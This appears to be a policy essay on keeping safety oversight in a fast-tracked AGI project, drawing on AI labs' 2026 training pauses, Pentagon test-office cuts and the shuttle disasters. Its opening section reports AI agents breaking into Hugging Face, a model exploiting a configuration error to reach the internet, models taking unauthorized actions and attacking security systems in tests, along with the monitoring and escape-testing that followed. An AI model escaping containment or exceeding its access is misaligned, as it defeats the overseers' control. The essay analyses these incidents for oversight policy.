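Private companies have already chosen to pause some of their AI work. OpenAI stopped some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It paused again in September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. Anthropic also paused some work after its models took unauthorized actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.

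| Company | What it paused | How long | What it did meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and its safeguards |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Had agents try to escape, then fixed the flaws they found |
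| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement-learning environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some | Built a new system to monitor those environments |

These pauses do well on all three questions. They affected the most capable models, the companies spent the time on safeguards, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. OpenAI now expects staff to pause any activity that triggers its most serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This is close to what Hastings-Woodhouse proposed. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. That is a lasting drag on OpenAI's pace, but the computing power goes directly to safety.

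Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work starting in early April, and let that work take priority over research where necessary. A government project could do the same if its managers had the authority to reassign people quickly.

It is less clear how much safer the pauses made the models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempts models to attack nearby security systems instead of solving a very hard task. OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56% of tests, and the newer one, Astra, never did. But OpenAI designed the test and credits Astra's behavior to several long-running lines of research, so the two-week pause explains at most part of the improvement. The September escape also came after OpenAI had spent weeks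 hardening its systems. METR and Redwood Research had not checked whether OpenAI's later repairs worked.

The companies also paused late, in every case after an incident, and Anthropic has admitted that its checks before release gave no warning of misbehavior this serious. Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints would come earlier, but they would depend on the same imperfect tests.

Bureaucracy could make such pauses rarer. A manager who expects to restart in two weeks can justify stopping a training run on a suspicion. If every change to the network needed a new security approval, the 11 days that OpenAI took in September might become several months, and managers would hesitate to stop. Managers who wanted to pause often would need fast approval for repairs, which is another reason for the project to copy Kessel Run's continuous authorization.

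### Whether waivers remove oversight first

A president who wanted a faster project could remove its safety checks along with the paperwork. The Pentagon did something similar to the independent office that oversees its weapons tests. Congress created that office in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, so the delay its reviews cause is deliberate.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, Scanlon reports. Only 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), so the order cut the staff by 72%. The Pentagon's total civilian workforce shrank by about 10% in 2025, according to Noury's *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog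 finds* (2026).

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff ended up with more programs than they could handle, including some in fields they knew little about. They lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped, and losing secure rooms hindered their work on classified programs. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 a year later. Some of the programs it dropped had finished testing or no longer existed, but it decided that others no longer needed its attention. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) estimated that the programs removed from the list covered at least $74.5 billion of weapons.

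By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 fast-track programs, and some of its staff feared that the military services would use the fast track to avoid tests required by law. The reorganization also abolished the office's unit for emerging technologies, though it created new units for cyber and space. An AGI project on the fast track might therefore get little independent testing unless Congress required it.

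Hegseth defended the cuts by saying a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. The office was back to 45 posts by January 2026. GAO didn't identify any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts, but this is only mildly reassuring, since an office with fewer reviewers will find fewer faults.

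The office has also taken its annual reports off its public website, although the law requires it to publish them there. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. That reason isn't absurd, but it would apply even more strongly to reports on an AGI project's failures.

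President Trump ordered a shorter contracting rulebook a month before the cuts to oversight, but the cuts took effect much faster. The test office was down to 30 posts by June 2025, while agencies were still rewriting the contracting rules a year later. Officials can abolish a post with a memo, but to remove a step from a purchasing process, they have to change regulations, contracts and habits. A rushed project might therefore lose its safety reviews within weeks but still have slow purchasing for years.

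Operation Warp Speed shows that this isn't inevitable, because officials cut months from vaccine production and kept the large trials. They had a strong regulator, and companies and the public both wanted proof that the vaccines were safe. An AGI project would have no equivalent regulator, and its users might be a few officials. A law creating Hastings-Woodhouse's board would be a start, but Congress also created the test office by law, and that did not protect the office's staff. Congress could also set a minimum number of staff for the board, fund it separately and bar the project's leader from dismissing its members.

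### Slow and unsafe at the same time

NASA's space shuttle program had layers of formal reviews and moved slowly. The shuttle first flew in April 1981, about three years later than planned, and NASA flew nine missions in 1985 after once promising dozens a year. The shuttle Challenger still broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in the cold. NASA had known for years that hot gas was damaging these seals. In 1985 the manager responsible for the boosters formally restricted launches because of the damage, then waived the restriction for every later flight, including Challenger's. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers objected,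 and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the disagreement.

NASA had postponed that launch several times in the previous week. Those delays did not fix the seals, and they added to the pressure to launch. The commission also found that NASA had cut its safety staff while trying to fly more often, and that nobody from the safety office took part in the decisive phone call.

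NASA then deliberately delayed further shuttle flights for 32 months and redesigned the joint that had failed. That joint did not destroy another shuttle, but on 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch 16 days earlier.

Engineers asked for photographs of Columbia's wing while the shuttle was still in orbit. Their request went through an engineering office instead of the managers running the flight. Those managers asked whether it was a formal requirement and then dropped it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have required proof that it was safe. Here bureaucracy slowed the safety work itself, during the only days when an answer might have helped. Managers were also trying to meet a fixed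 date in February 2004 for a part of the space station, and some had a screen saver that counted down to it.

Famous failures can mislead in the same way as famous successes. More than 100 shuttle flights brought their crews home safely, and some of NASA's delays probably prevented accidents that we don't know about. The two investigations show only that an agency can ignore a known danger despite years of delay and many layers of review.

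An AGI project that was a year late could face similar pressure, especially if officials had justified it as a way to beat China. It might also be able to catch up suddenly, because chips and methods improve while a project waits. OpenAI says its computing capacity, measured in gigawatts, roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, a project that started six months late could begin with about 1.7 times as much capacity. If it used the extra capacity to jump to a much larger model, it would skip the smaller ones whose failures its researchers might have learned from.

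The project could avoid this by increasing its models' size in steps and testing each one, as Hastings-Woodhouse's reporting rules would require. Methods for making AI safe may improve during the wait, and if private companies kept working, the project could learn some of the missing lessons from their models. But a project leader who already had to explain a year's delay to the president would find it hard to ask for extra steps. The Columbia board recommended that NASA set up an independent engineering authority, with its own funding, to control technical requirements and all waivers of them. Under a similar arrangement, the people responsible for an AGI project's schedule could not waive its safety tests.
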